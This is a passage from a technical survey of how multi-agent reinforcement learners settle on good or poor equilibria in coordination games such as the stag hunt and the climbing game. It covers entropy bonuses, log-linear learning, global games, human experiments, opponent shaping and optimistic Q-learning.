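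Their experiment uses a stag hunt that pays each agent 3 if both hunt stag and 1.5 if both hunt hare. If only one hunts stag, that agent gets 0 and the other gets 2. Both agents begin near the stag equilibrium. Their exploration rates start low, rise to a peak halfway through the run and fall back to zero. The agents leave the stag equilibrium during the rise and end at the hare equilibrium, where each earns half as much as before. The same calculation as above gives a critical temperature of about 0.36 for this game if both agents use the same temperature.

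Exploration by one agent is enough to move both to the worse equilibrium. Suppose that in the running game agent 2 always takes the action with the higher expected payoff, while agent 1 raises its temperature t. While agent 2 plays A, agent 1 plays A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1/t)), which drops below 2/3 once t exceeds about 1.44. Agent 2 then switches to B, and agent 1's probability of playing A falls to about 20%. It falls further as agent 1 cools.

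### Exploration can multiply or divide the reward

Exploration has the opposite effect in a game where the better equilibrium is also risk-dominant. Leonardos and Piliouras give an example in which both agents receive 1 at the first equilibrium, while one receives 1.5 and the other 1.8 at the second. A temporary rise in exploration permanently moves the agents from the first equilibrium to the second.

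The earlier variant of the stag hunt, in which hunting hare always yields 1 and the threshold is 1/4, behaves the same way. Two agents stuck on hare leave it if their temperature exceeds about 0.28, and they hunt stag when they cool. In symmetric two-by-two coordination games, enough exploration followed by cooling leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium, whichever equilibrium the agents started from.

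Leonardos and Piliouras prove that for any number M, however large, temporary exploration eventually multiplies every agent's reward by at least M in some games and divides it by at least M in others. In each case this happens for a set of starting policies with positive area, and exploration by a single agent can be enough.

Small changes to the running game produce both results. Adding a constant to an agent's reward whenever its partner plays A does not affect the agent's own choice between A and B, so the agents learn identically and the critical temperature stays at 0.321. Adding 1,996 raises the reward for (A,A) to 2,000 each, while (B,B) still gives 2, so exploring above the critical temperature moves the agents to (B,B) and divides their reward by 1,000. Subtracting 3.998 instead lowers the reward for (A,A) to 0.002, so the same move multiplies their reward by 1,000.

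If the agents' interests differ, the timing of exploration can also affect which equilibrium they reach. In the Battle of the Sexes, the two parts of the surface are connected. When Leonardos and Piliouras changed only agent 2's exploration schedule, the pair ended at a different equilibrium.

### Coefficients and the scale of rewards

A temperature of 0.321 is high or low only relative to the size of the rewards. Multiplying every reward by 10 raises the critical temperature to 3.21. Dividing the rewards in the running game by 4, so that the largest is 1, lowers it to 0.080. Dividing them instead by their standard deviation under uniform play, about 1.48, lowers it to 0.217.

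Some experimenters use far smaller coefficients, such as the 0.001 that Papoudakis and colleagues use for their centralised-critic methods. That is about 320 times too small to remove the stag equilibrium in the running game, and about 80 times too small even if the largest reward is 1. Such a small bonus barely changes the boundary between the basins, so if agents start from near-uniform policies and end at (B,B), they would have ended there without it.

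Other experimenters do use entropy coefficients above the critical value, including Christianos and colleagues, who started theirs at 4 or more and then reduced it. With ordinary policy gradient in the running stag hunt example, such a schedule would erase any initial preference for the stag and then lead the agents to (B,B) as the coefficient fell. A designer whose agents are already pretrained to hunt the stag would therefore do better with a small coefficient.

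In longer tasks, a small coefficient can have more influence early in training. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 4 only if it makes twelve correct choices in a row, each between two actions. While it still chooses at random, it gets the last eleven choices right only about once in 2,048 attempts. A correct first choice then raises its expected return by only about 0.002, so even a coefficient of 0.001 noticeably weakens its preference for the correct action. As the later choices improve, the difference in return grows and the bonus matters less. The bonus's influence therefore depends on how large the coefficient is relative to the difference in expected return between actions, which can be much smaller than the rewards.

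### Escaping a bad start

*Maximum Entropy Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives the best-known argument that entropy can solve the problem. Its algorithm, HASAC, maximises the team's reward plus a temperature times the sum of all agents' entropies. The agents update one after another, each taking account of the earlier updates. Liu, Zhong and colleagues prove that no round of exact updates lowers this objective and that the policies converge to a quantal response equilibrium. Like Cen and colleagues' theorem, this result does not determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

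Their test is a common-payoff game with three actions. Both agents receive 5 at (A,A), 10 at (B,B), 20 at (C,C) and −20 for any mismatch. Both start with a 60% probability of A and 20% each of B and C, as if early training had drawn them to a mediocre solution. With such a partner, A earns −5 on average, B −14 and C −12. MAPPO and HAPPO (a version of PPO in which agents update in turn) therefore move to (A,A) and stay there, while HASAC reaches (C,C).

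Whether HASAC escapes depends on the temperature. Liu and colleagues calculated where exact updates lead:

| Temperature | Most likely action after convergence | Its probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1.00 |
| 2 | A | 1.00 |
| 5 | A | 0.98 |
| 10 | C | 0.96 |
| 15 | C | 0.74 |
| 20 | C | 0.47 |

The change happens when the fixed point near A disappears, at a temperature of about 7.9 according to a numerical solution. In Liu and colleagues' training runs, agents already reached C at a temperature of 5. The researchers suggest that randomness from sampling the replay buffer explains the difference. At a temperature of 20, the agents choose C less than half the time, so the temperature would have to fall for them to benefit from finding it.

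The same process that drove agents away from the stag helps them in this game. Against a partner that chooses uniformly at random, A averages −11.7, B −10 and C −6.7. A high temperature weakens the agents' initial preference for A, and the averages then favour C, the best action. With exact updates, even ordinary policy gradient would reach (C,C) from a uniform start, because C initially has the highest average and its lead only grows. HASAC therefore solves a problem created by the biased start. The game does not test whether HASAC can reach an equilibrium whose action does badly against random partners.

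In games with more than two actions, entropy sometimes helps even then. In the penalty game, for example, a moderate bonus gives a small shared preference for A or C time to grow. Agents in the stag hunt cannot benefit this way because the game has only one good action.

Liu and colleagues also found that HASAC performed best on 31 of 35 tasks from six larger benchmarks. This is weaker evidence about equilibrium selection, because HASAC differs from MAPPO and HAPPO in other ways, such as learning from stored experience. In a closer comparison, they replaced HASAC's random policies with deterministic ones plus a fixed amount of noise, on a task where several agents control a simulated robot. The original HASAC got higher returns, and its returns varied less between runs. This suggests that learning random policies helps in that task, but higher returns alone do not show that the agents escaped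 a worse equilibrium.

### Potential functions and rare mistakes

Game theorists have a general way to predict what noise does in such games. A potential function assigns one number to each joint action so that, whenever an agent switches alone, the number changes by exactly as much as that agent's own reward. For the running stag hunt, the following values work:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
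|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 1 | 0 |
| Agent 1 plays B | 0 | 2 |

If agent 1 switches from A to B while agent 2 plays A, its reward falls from 4 to 3 and the potential falls from 1 to 0. If it switches from B to A while agent 2 plays B, its reward and the potential both fall from 2 to 0. The potential is highest at (B,B), although both agents earn more at (A,A), because it excludes the 3 units that each agent receives whenever its partner plays A.

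In a common-payoff game, the shared reward is a potential function, so its maximum is the best outcome for the team. Leonardos and Piliouras prove that smooth Q-learners with fixed temperatures always increase the sum of the potential and each agent's entropy, weighted by that agent's temperature. A high temperature flattens this sum until, in their examples, only one peak remains, near uniform play. In one typical example, two agents with ten actions each played a game with random potential values between 0 and 10. From 100 different starting points, raising and then lowering exploration brought every pair to the same joint action, the global maximum.

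Log-linear learning models agents that keep making occasional mistakes. At each step, one randomly chosen agent revises its action by Boltzmann choice, knowing what each action would earn against the others' current actions. In a potential game, the long-run share of time spent at each joint action is proportional to exp(potential/T), where T is the temperature. As T approaches zero, only the joint actions with the highest potential keep a positive share. Game theorists call these joint actions stochastically stable.

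The stag hunt that Garrido-Merchán uses has different rewards from the running game but the same losses from deviating alone, so its potential differs only by a constant and its long-run shares apply to both:

| Temperature | Time at the stag equilibrium | Time at the hare equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26% | 43% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 85% |
| 0.1 | 0.005% | 99.995% |

The players spend the remaining time mismatched, with one choosing stag and the other hare. They both choose hare most of the time because a player who deviates from it by mistake loses 2 in payoff, compared with 1 for deviating from stag. At a temperature of 0.1, a pair needs about 44,000 revisions on average to move from stag to hare, but about 970 million to move back.

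Garrido-Merchán concludes that noisy independent learners select the equilibrium that best withstands a partner's mistakes, and that more data or larger networks will not change this. Mohammadi and colleagues' 2026 theorems on large populations support this conclusion for risk-neutral agents in two-action games. The conclusion holds for log-linear learning in the stag hunt, but it does not hold for noisy learning in general. In common-payoff games, log-linear learning selects the best outcome. Q-learning and policy-gradient agents also behave differently from log-linear learners, because they usually update at the same time and estimate averages over their partners' varying actions.

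### Why the long-run result may not help in training

In the climbing game, the potential is highest at (A,A), where the payoff is 11, so log-linear learning with rare mistakes eventually spends almost all its time there. At a temperature of 1, it already spends 97% of its time there. But Claus and Boutilier's Q-learners, which also used Boltzmann choice and a falling temperature, ended at (B,B), where the payoff is 7.

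One reason is that the agents would need a long time to escape. A log-linear pair at (B,B) can reach (A,A) by changing one action at a time, for example through (C,B), where the reward is 6, and (C,A), where it is 0. Reaching (A,A) takes about 3,300 revisions on average at a temperature of 1 and about 2.8 million at 0.5. If the temperature falls too fast for the agents to make this move, they remain at (B,B). Escape is harder still for the Q-learners because their estimate for A averages over many earlier penalties, whereas a log-linear agent whose partner happens to play A immediately values A at 11.

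The long-run theory therefore identifies the outcome that would prevail given enough time at a low temperature. A training run is finite, so its result can depend mainly on where the agents started and which fixed point they followed as the temperature fell.

### Selecting equilibria in games with many states

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extends these long-run results to games with several stages and states. A critic estimates each agent's expected return for every joint action in every state. The actor uses these estimates as the payoffs of a matrix game and applies a rule such as log-linear learning.

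The proof works backwards from the last stage, where the payoffs are fixed, so the existing theory for matrix games applies. As play in the last stage settles into its long-run pattern, the estimated value of reaching each final state settles too. The payoffs in the previous stage therefore approach fixed values, and the same argument applies to each earlier stage in turn. If a suitable potential function exists, then as mistakes become rare, log-linear learning selects the policies that maximise it. In a task with a shared reward, these are the best policies for the team.

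Their example is a two-stage stag hunt in which both agents must choose the stag twice to receive 3.75 each, while hunting hare together gives them 1 each. They ran 100 trials of 10,000 updates, starting from uniform policies. With log-linear learning, play concentrated on the hare.

They then replaced log-linear learning with a rule that Marden and colleagues had designed to find the highest total reward. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent nearly always repeats its action, and a discontent one picks an action at random. If the joint action changes or the agent was already discontent, it becomes content with probability ε^(1 − r), where r is its reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and ε is a small number. With this rule, play in the two-stage game concentrated on the stag.

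The running stag hunt shows why. Dividing the game's rewards by 4 gives each agent 1 at (A,A) and 0.5 at (B,B). If two discontent agents happen to play (A,A), both become content with certainty. At (B,B), each becomes content with probability ε^0.5, so both do with probability ε, or 1% if ε is 0.01. Leaving either equilibrium takes one rare experiment by a content agent, so neither is much harder to leave than the other, but discontent agents settle on (A,A) much more easily.

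This rule also uses randomness, but it favours the stag because agents search more when their rewards are low. An ordinary entropy bonus encourages the same amount of randomness whether the agents earn 2 or 4. Marden and colleagues' rule can also select outcomes that are not equilibria. In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, it would select mutual cooperation because that outcome has the highest total reward, 6.

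Zhang and colleagues' method requires agents to observe one another's actions and to store a value for every joint action, and the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Their guarantees about which equilibrium the agents reach also apply only in the long run and give no rate of convergence. Cen and colleagues bound the time needed to reach an equilibrium but do not control which one the agents reach.

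## Uncertainty about other agents and what modelling them changes

It is natural to blame the hare equilibrium on agents' uncertainty about one another, but that phrase covers four different conditions:

- The agent does not know its partner's policy.
- The agent knows the policy, but the policy is random.
- The policy is changing because the partner is learning.
- The agent has too few samples to estimate its average reward accurately.

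More information removes some of these and leaves others untouched.

### What an independent learner's estimate contains

In the stag hunt example, an independent Q-learner's estimate for A is a running average of 4s and 0s. Once the starting values have faded, Q(A)/4 is the share of its recent A rounds in which the partner also played A, and Q(B) − 2 is the corresponding share for its recent B rounds.

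These estimates average over the randomness in the partner's policy, so a uniform partner brings Q(A) to about 2. With few samples, the estimates are noisy. For example, three tries of A against that partner give 4 every time with probability 1/8 and 0 every time with the same probability. The estimates also lag behind changes in the partner's policy. If the partner switches from uniform play to always playing A and the learning rate is 0.1, Q(A) rises from 2 to only 3.3 after ten more tries.

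The learner stores nothing about its partner, so uncertainty about the partner's policy plays no part in its calculations. An estimate of 2 is the same after ten rounds as after ten thousand. The learner still acts as if it had a belief about the partner for each of its own actions, and these beliefs can conflict. For example, with Q(A) at 2 and Q(B) at 2.2, it treats the partner as playing A half the time when it evaluates A, but a fifth of the time when it evaluates B.

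This conflict can delay coordination for many rounds. Suppose the agent has settled on B with Q(A) at 1, and its partner then switches permanently to A. The agent now receives 3 in nearly every round. That reward is possible only if the partner plays A, but the agent uses it to update only Q(B). It must try A eleven times before Q(A) passes 3, which takes about 220 rounds if it explores A in 5% of them. A joint-action learner that already knew the four rewards, and started with a 25% belief that its partner would play A, would switch after eight rounds at the same learning rate of 0.1.

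Modelling the partner helps an agent follow a partner that has already moved to the stag, but it helps much less when both agents start out playing at random. One possible partner flips a fair coin every round, and the agent knows this. Another has settled on A or B for good, and the agent thinks each equally likely. In the first round, A averages 2 and B averages 2.5 against either partner. From the second round on, the agent knows what the settled partner does and averages 3, while against the coin-flipper it still averages 2.5. The agent can learn the settled partner's choice without hunting the stag, because B pays 3 or 2 depending on that choice.

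Knowing the partner's policy exactly isn't enough to reach the stag equilibrium either. The slope 3y − 2 in the earlier calculations uses the partner's true probability of playing A, not an estimate. Agents that follow it from a uniform start therefore know each other's current policies at every step, and they still end at (B,B).

### Global games

Game theorists argue that players might avoid the better equilibrium because of strategic uncertainty, meaning that even when everyone knows the payoffs, players may not know which equilibrium the others will aim for. This explanation does not depend on trial and error or random exploration.

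In *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, van Damme and Carlsson (1993) showed that slight uncertainty about payoffs can determine which equilibrium players choose. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range of possible games, and each player observes them with a small private error. Van Damme and Carlsson proved that in two-by-two games, as these errors approach zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated strategies leaves only the risk-dominant choice.

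In the running stag hunt, for example, an agent could receive a bonus z whenever it plays A, whatever its partner does. If the partner plays A with probability p, A's advantage over B is then 3p − 2 + z. The original game has z = 0. When z is above 2, A is better even if the partner never plays it, and when z is below −1, B is better even if the partner always plays A. Between these values, both (A,A) and (B,B) are equilibria.

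Now suppose each agent sees z with a small symmetric error, and that before looking it considered all values about equally likely. Its partner's reading is then as likely to be above its own as below. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. An agent that reads a value below −1 plays B.
2. An agent whose reading is exactly −1 expects its partner's reading to be lower half the time, and in those cases the partner plays B. So p is at most 1/2, and A's advantage is at most 1.5 − 2 − 1 = −1.5. This agent also plays B, and so do agents with slightly higher readings.
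3. The same argument applies at the new boundary. If everyone with a reading below c plays B, an agent that reads c expects A's advantage to be at most c − 1/2, so B keeps spreading until c reaches 1/2.
4. Starting from readings above 2, the mirror image of this argument spreads A downwards until it also reaches 1/2.

Each agent therefore plays A if its reading is above 1/2 and B if it is below. When the true z is 0 and the errors are tiny, both agents play B, even though they know the payoffs almost exactly and know that (A,A) yields twice as much.

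Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare summarise the general result by describing risk dominance as roughly a best response to a uniform belief. This only partly resembles premise 1, because only the agent at the cutoff thinks its partner is equally likely to play A or B. At z = 0 with tiny errors, each agent is almost certain that its partner will play B. A newly initialised learner, by contrast, faces a partner that acts at random.

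The theory's predictions can also be less definite in larger games. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities*, by Frankel, Morris and Pauzner, extends the theory to any number of players and actions, for games in which players have more incentive to choose higher actions when others do. A single strategy profile still survives as the errors vanish, but which one may depend on how the errors are distributed.

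### Coordination experiments with people

People avoid the better equilibrium too. In the best-known experiments, the economists van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, had groups play a game of the same type as the weak-link game described earlier. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, gives the full design. Each of 14 to 16 people chose an effort from 1 to 7 and received, in dollars,

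0.60 + 0.20 · (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 · (own effort)

Some of the resulting payoffs were:

| | Group minimum 7 | Group minimum 4 | Group minimum 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Choose 4 | impossible | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Choose 1 | impossible | impossible | 0.70 |

Every outcome in which all participants choose the same effort is an equilibrium, and the best is for everyone to choose 7. The participants could not communicate, and after each round they normally learned only the lowest effort chosen in the group.

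The players' first choices varied widely, but within ten rounds 72% had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters then made effort free, 84% immediately chose 7, the highest effort, and by the fifth round 96% had done so. After the cost returned, 84% reached the lowest effort within five rounds.

The free-effort rounds show that the participants understood the game and wanted the higher payoff. When effort cost money, overestimating the others' effort lowered a participant's payoff. Raising one's effort by one unit gains 10 cents if everyone else's effort is already at least that high and loses 10 cents otherwise, so it raises the expected payoff only if the chance of gaining is above one half. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must then be at least 95% likely to choose the higher effort. If the others choose uniformly at random, the best reply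 is an effort of 1, whereas with only one random partner it would be 4. Crawford remarks that most people seem to regard the highest effort as a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

These results show that coordination can fail without an exploration schedule, since none made the participants' first choices random. But the spread of those choices had much the same effect as exploration has in learning agents. It made high effort unprofitable, and each person who lowered their effort gave the others more reason to lower theirs.

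Crawford also observes that the participants seemed to use past rounds mainly to predict the others. They did not seem to choose high effort to influence the others' later choices, except when the same two people played together repeatedly. One person's example could hardly raise the minimum in a group of 15, but setting an example can be worthwhile with a single partner that learns.

### Exploring in order to influence a partner

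Suppose an agent's partner is a simple learner that starts with one imagined observation of A and one of B, counts the agent's actions, and plays its best reply to the resulting frequencies. It begins with B. If the agent plays A twice, the partner has counted three As and one B, so the frequency of A is 75%, above the two-thirds threshold, and the partner switches to A. The agent earns 0 in each of the first two rounds and 4 in every later round if it keeps playing A, compared with 2 in every round if it had always played B.

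Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the agent values later rewards. If it multiplies each successive reward by a discount factor γ and needs n rounds to win its partner over, the effort is worthwhile when γⁿ is above 1/2. For n = 2, γ only has to exceed 0.71. If the partner has already seen a hundred Bs, however, n rises to 202 and γ must exceed 0.9965. Winning the partner over takes fewer rounds early in learning, which is when ordinary learners are abandoning the stag.

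Chalkiadakis and Boutilier (2003), in *Coordination in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, put this kind of reasoning into a general Bayesian model. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the possible games, another over its partners' possible strategies, and whatever history it needs to predict their actions. Together these make up its belief state b. In a repeated matrix game, the value of an action a is

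Q(a, b) = Σ Pr(a′ | b) Σ Pr(r | a, a′, b) · [r + γ V(b′)]

where the sums run over the partner's action a′ and the reward r, and b′ is the belief state after the agent has seen both. V(b′) is the value of acting as well as possible from then on. No separate exploration rule is necessary. An action that looks poor now can still have the highest value if it may reveal something useful or lead the partner to behave differently.

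Solving these equations exactly is usually infeasible, so Chalkiadakis and Boutilier tested two approximations. One looks a single step ahead in belief space. The other samples possible games and adds to each action's value the average gain from learning that action's true value. In the experiments, both assumed that the partner draws its actions from a fixed distribution. This assumption leaves the agent's influence on its partner out of the calculation, because a fixed distribution doesn't respond to the agent's actions. It also means the agent learns the same amount about its partner whichever action it takes. The experiments therefore test the value of learning about rewards far more than the value of influencing a partner.

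Pairs of agents played the penalty game with noisy rewards, in 30 runs for each method. With an average penalty of −20 and γ at 0.95, the sampling method reached one of the two best equilibria 25 times, the worse equilibrium once and no equilibrium four times. The look-ahead method reached a best equilibrium 14 times and the worse one 16 times. Three older methods that steer exploration towards the best equilibria found one in almost every run, but incurred so many penalties before reaching it that both Bayesian methods earned considerably more discounted reward.

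At a penalty of −100, the Bayesian agents received strong prior information about the rewards but still settled on the worse equilibrium in 22 and 23 of 30 runs. They earned much more than the comparison methods, two of which reached a best equilibrium every time. A rough calculation shows how agents can earn more despite settling on the worse equilibrium. Moving permanently from a reward of 2 to a reward of 10 adds 8/(1 − γ) to the discounted return, or 160 when γ is 0.95. Each penalty of −100 is 102 below the reward for staying put, so two early penalties would wipe out the gain. With a penalty of −20, it would take eight.

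A higher discount factor also helped in a longer task, Chain World. Two agents had to keep choosing the same action, state after state, to reach a reward of 10. At any point they could both choose the other action instead, which gave them a reward of 2 and sent them back to the start. The sampling method learned the best policy in 7 of 30 runs at γ = 0.99 and in 3 at γ = 0.75.

It can thus be sensible for agents to settle on a Pareto-dominated equilibrium if the penalties they incur while learning matter. This reasoning does not apply to agents trained in a simulator, where a penalty wastes nothing but computing time and only the final policy matters. Most of the experiments discussed so far trained agents this way.

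### Anticipating the partner's next update

Policy-gradient agents can also take their partner's learning into account by choosing a policy for its effect on the partner's next update as well as for its immediate reward. This approach is often called opponent shaping, and Shcherbinin and colleagues trace it to the 2018 method LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness).

In the running game, suppose agent 1 expects agent 2 to take one ordinary gradient step of size η, which moves y to y + η(3x − 2). If agent 1 maximises its reward after that step, its slope in x becomes

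(3y − 2) + 3η(3x − 2) + 3η(3x + 1)

The first part is the ordinary slope. The second corrects that slope for the partner's expected change in y. The third accounts for agent 1's influence on the partner, since raising x increases the partner's next y at a rate of 3η, and agent 1 gains 3x + 1 for each unit of y.

At a uniform start with η = 0.1, the three parts are −0.5, −0.15 and +0.75. Prediction without influence pushes the agent further towards B, because an agent that foresees its partner's drift towards B has even more reason to play B. Including influence brings the total to +0.1, so the agent moves towards the stag. This happens only if the step size η is greater than 1/12.

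The influence part also differs between the running game and the earlier variant, even though their ordinary gradients are identical. The variant subtracts 3 from the payoff whenever the partner plays A, which makes (B,B) the better equilibrium. In the variant, agent 1 gains only 3x − 2 per unit of y, so the third part falls to −0.15 and the total is −0.8, which correctly moves the agent toward B.

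If both agents learn this way with η = 0.1, the dividing line for agents with equal probabilities falls from 0.667 to 0.479, and the share of starting points that lead to the good equilibrium grows from 22% to 54%. If only agent 1 learns this way, looking one such step ahead is not enough to reach that equilibrium from a uniform start. Agent 2's probability falls to 0.45 while agent 1's rises only to 0.51, and from there both agents drift to B.

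The method requires the agent to know its partner's rewards and step size, or to estimate their effect from experience. When both agents use it, each wrongly treats the other as an ordinary learner.

### The Meta-MAPG experiments

Shcherbinin and colleagues studied Meta-MAPG, a method that accounts for several future policy updates. It adds two corrections to the ordinary policy gradient. The own-learning term captures how an agent's current policy affects its own later updates, and the peer-learning term captures how that policy affects the other agents' updates.

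On a grid of 441 starting points in the stag hunt, the cooperative basin grew from 27.0% under ordinary policy gradient to 42.6% under Meta-MAPG. The starting points that switched lay along the boundary between the two basins. From 72 starting points, Meta-MAPG usually reached the cooperative equilibrium and ordinary policy gradient usually did not. No starting point had the reverse result.

They then removed each term in turn, using 100 paired random seeds:

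| Method | Cooperation in the stag hunt | Cooperation in the iterated prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy gradient | 27% | 8% |
| Own-learning term only | 27% | 8% |
| Peer-learning term only | 42% | 32% |
| Both terms | 42% | 37% |

The own-learning term made no difference in either game, possibly because an agent's slope does not depend on its own probability. In the running stag hunt, for example, the slope is 3y − 2, so when agents adjust probabilities directly, changing an agent's probability does not affect its own next step.

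The 95% confidence intervals for the stag hunt overlap slightly (19% to 36% without the peer term, 33% to 52% with it), so the grid gives the stronger evidence for that game. The intervals for the iterated prisoner's dilemma are far apart. That game is a different problem because cooperation depends on how each agent expects the other to respond later. Shaping helps more in the prisoner's dilemma than in the stag hunt, though most runs still fail.

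Two further checks support the interpretation. Increasing the weight on the corrections from 0 to 5 steadily raised the cooperative share from 29.8% to 62.8%. Larger steps alone do not explain the gain, because the ordinary method with steps as large as Meta-MAPG's early ones reached cooperation from only 27.2% of starting points, compared with 43.3% for Meta-MAPG.

The corrections can push agents away from the equilibrium they were supposed to reach, which is a reason to switch them off later. At a Nash equilibrium, the ordinary gradient and the own-learning term are zero, but the peer-learning term generally is not. In a textbook duopoly, for example, two firms with no costs each choose an output, and the price is 1 minus the total output. In equilibrium, each produces 1/3 and earns 0.111. If each firm anticipates one learning step of size 0.1 by the other, it has an incentive to overproduce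 so that its rival cuts back. Both end up producing 0.346 and earning 0.107.

Shcherbinin and colleagues therefore propose "shape-then-cool", which applies the corrections until the agents have entered the desired basin, then fades them out so that the local convergence guarantee of ordinary policy gradient applies. In a test with 80 seeds, cooperation rates were 31.25% for ordinary gradients, 41.25% with permanent corrections and 42.5% with the schedule. The schedule made no detectable difference compared with permanent corrections in that game. This is unsurprising, because a softmax policy that puts nearly all its probability on one action hardly responds to any gradient, so the peer term fades near a deterministic equilibrium even without a schedule.

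The results with neural networks are weak. In a kitchen layout of the cooking game Overcooked where neither agent can make soup alone, the median return was zero for every method. The version with only the peer term had the highest average, 4.77 against 3.10 for independent PPO, but almost all of that average came from one run out of 25, which scored 117. Four of the PPO runs learned something, so by that count PPO was more reliable. Switching the corrections off at a fixed time produced no successful runs. On three simpler tasks the methods barely differed. The neural version used a simplified stand-in for the peer-learning term, so these runs are weaker evidence about the full method than the stag hunt experiments are.

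### When the safe equilibrium is the better choice

The comparison between equilibria has so far assumed that the partner always plays its equilibrium action. A deployed agent may meet a partner that makes mistakes or that it never trained with. In the running game, if the partner at (A,A) switches to B with probability δ, the agent's average reward falls to 4 − 4δ. If the partner at (B,B) switches to A with the same probability, the agent's average reward rises to 2 + δ.

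*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* measured this trade-off on a nine-by-nine grid where agents collect a stag or a hare and then meet to receive their payoffs. Pairs that learned to hunt stag earned a team return near 60 per episode, and pairs that learned to hunt hare earned about 20. The researchers then varied the probability that the partner took a fixed action, such as always moving in one direction. The hare hunters kept most of their return at every probability tested, while the stag hunters' return fell sharply.

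The study reports robustness as the share of the original return that remains, which favours agents whose original return was low. A stag-hunting pair would have to lose two-thirds of its return before it earned less than an undisturbed hare-hunting pair. In the running game with δ at 0.3, an agent at (A,A) keeps 70% of its original reward and an agent at (B,B) gets 115%, but the first still earns 2.8 and the second 2.3. The safe equilibrium gives the higher reward only when δ is above 0.4.

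With a harsher penalty, the safe choice is better even when the partner is much less likely to fail. In the earlier version where hunting the stag alone gives a payoff of −10, the stag is worth hunting only if the partner fails less than one time in twelve.

The study's experimental results are the reverse of what its definition of the risk parameter, τ, implies. The study defines τ through the entropic risk measure described earlier, with β = −τ, so a τ near zero means risk-neutral and a large τ means very risk-averse. But agents with τ of at least 0.5 hunted the stag, those with τ of 0.05 or less hunted the hare, and the text describes the low values as the risk-averse ones. By the definition, hunting the stag against a uniform partner is worth 1.99 at τ = 0.005 and only 0.68 at τ = 1, compared with 2 for the hare, so the agents with large τ should have been the ones to avoid the stag.

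The most likely explanation is that the code uses the parameter in inverse form. The study's risk-neutral baseline also learned to hunt the stag, which fits the idea that low τ meant strong risk aversion. If so, the experiment agrees with the theory, but the evidence is weak because all the training runs used a single seed. The study also calls the hare equilibrium risk-dominant, although the two equilibria tie in the payoff matrix alone, where an agent loses 2 by deviating from either. Any aversion to risk breaks that tie in favour of the hare. On the grid, the stags' greater distance from the starting points may also favour the hare.

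In the same study's Overcooked experiments, when the partner acted on its own policy only 70% of the time, moderately risk-averse agents retained 60% to 80% of their return, while the risk-neutral and Nash-based agents retained less than 40%. The risk-averse agents also earned two to three times as much as their partners when paired with Nash-based agents they had not encountered before. Both agents receive the same reward for delivering soup, so that gap must come from the extra rewards for steps such as filling the pot. It shows that the risk-averse agents did more of the work, but it doesn't establish that the team delivered more soup.

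Caution about a partner can raise the return. *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion* (Qu, Lanzetti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same risk measure, with τ in its standard direction, and describes it as preparing for an imagined adversary. The adversary changes the partner's policy to lower the agent's return, and is penalised more for larger changes. In one of the paper's examples, two robots push an object towards a target at distance 1. Both receive a penalty of half the squared error, and each receives a further penalty of half the square of its own force. Risk-neutral robots each push with a force of 1/3, since each leaves part of the work to the other. With the entropy weight at 1, robots with τ = 1 push with a force of 0.4 on average, which is the best common level for the pair. Greater risk aversion makes them push too hard, and their returns fall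 again.

Risk aversion has opposite effects in the two games because of how the agents' efforts combine. A risk-averse robot can guard against its partner slacking off by pushing harder to make up the shortfall. Extra effort doesn't help a hunter in the same position, because it cannot bring down the stag alone, so a risk-averse hunter turns to the hare.

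## Optimism and the assumption that partners will cooperate

If agents abandon the stag because they average over a partner's random actions, agents that don't average should keep hunting it. Several learning rules replace the average with something closer to the best reward an action can bring, so they test the explanation as well as offering a remedy. In the climbing game, this replacement changes both agents' first choice from C to A:

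| Action | Agent 1's average | Agent 1's best reward | Agent 2's average | Agent 2's best reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.33 | 11 | −6.33 | 11 |
| B | −7.67 | 7 | −5.67 | 7 |
| C | 3.67 | 6 | 1.67 | 5 |

The averages assume a uniformly random partner. The best rewards are the same for any partner that tries every action from time to time.

### Keeping the best reward

Lauer and Riedmiller (2000), in *An Algorithm for Distributed Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced the purest version, distributed Q-learning. In a matrix game, each agent updates the action it has just taken by

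Q(a) ← max(Q(a), r)

so an estimate can rise but never fall. In a game with many states, the agent compares its old estimate with r + γ max Q(s′, u) instead, where s′ is the next state, u ranges over the agent's actions there and γ is the discount factor. A second rule concerns the policy. The agent keeps its current action until another one has a strictly higher estimate.

In one possible run on the climbing game, all estimates start at −30, the lowest reward in the table, and both agents initially favour C.

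| Round | Actions | Reward | Agent 1's estimates (A, B, C) | Agent 2's estimates (A, B, C) | Favoured actions afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C, C | 5 | −30, −30, 5 | −30, −30, 5 | C, C |
| 2 | C, B | 6 | −30, −30, 6 | −30, 6, 5 | C, B |
| 3 | B, B | 7 | −30, 7, 6 | −30, 7, 5 | B, B |
| 4 | A, B | −30 | unchanged | unchanged | B, B |
| 5 | A, A | 11 | 11, 7, 6 | 11, 7, 5 | A, A |
| 6 | A, B | −30 | unchanged | unchanged | A, A |

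The first three rounds follow the same path that takes ordinary learners to (B,B). In round 5, both agents happen to explore A together. An ordinary Q-learner with an estimate of −29 for A and a learning rate of 0.1 would raise that estimate only to −25, but a distributed Q-learner switches to A at once, and the penalty in round 6 doesn't make it switch back.

Optimism removes the effect of averaging, but the agents must still try (A,A) at least once to learn its reward. If each explores in 5% of rounds, they try A together about once in 3,600 rounds and have a 94% chance of doing so within 10,000. With a third agent, all three would try A together only once in 216,000 rounds.

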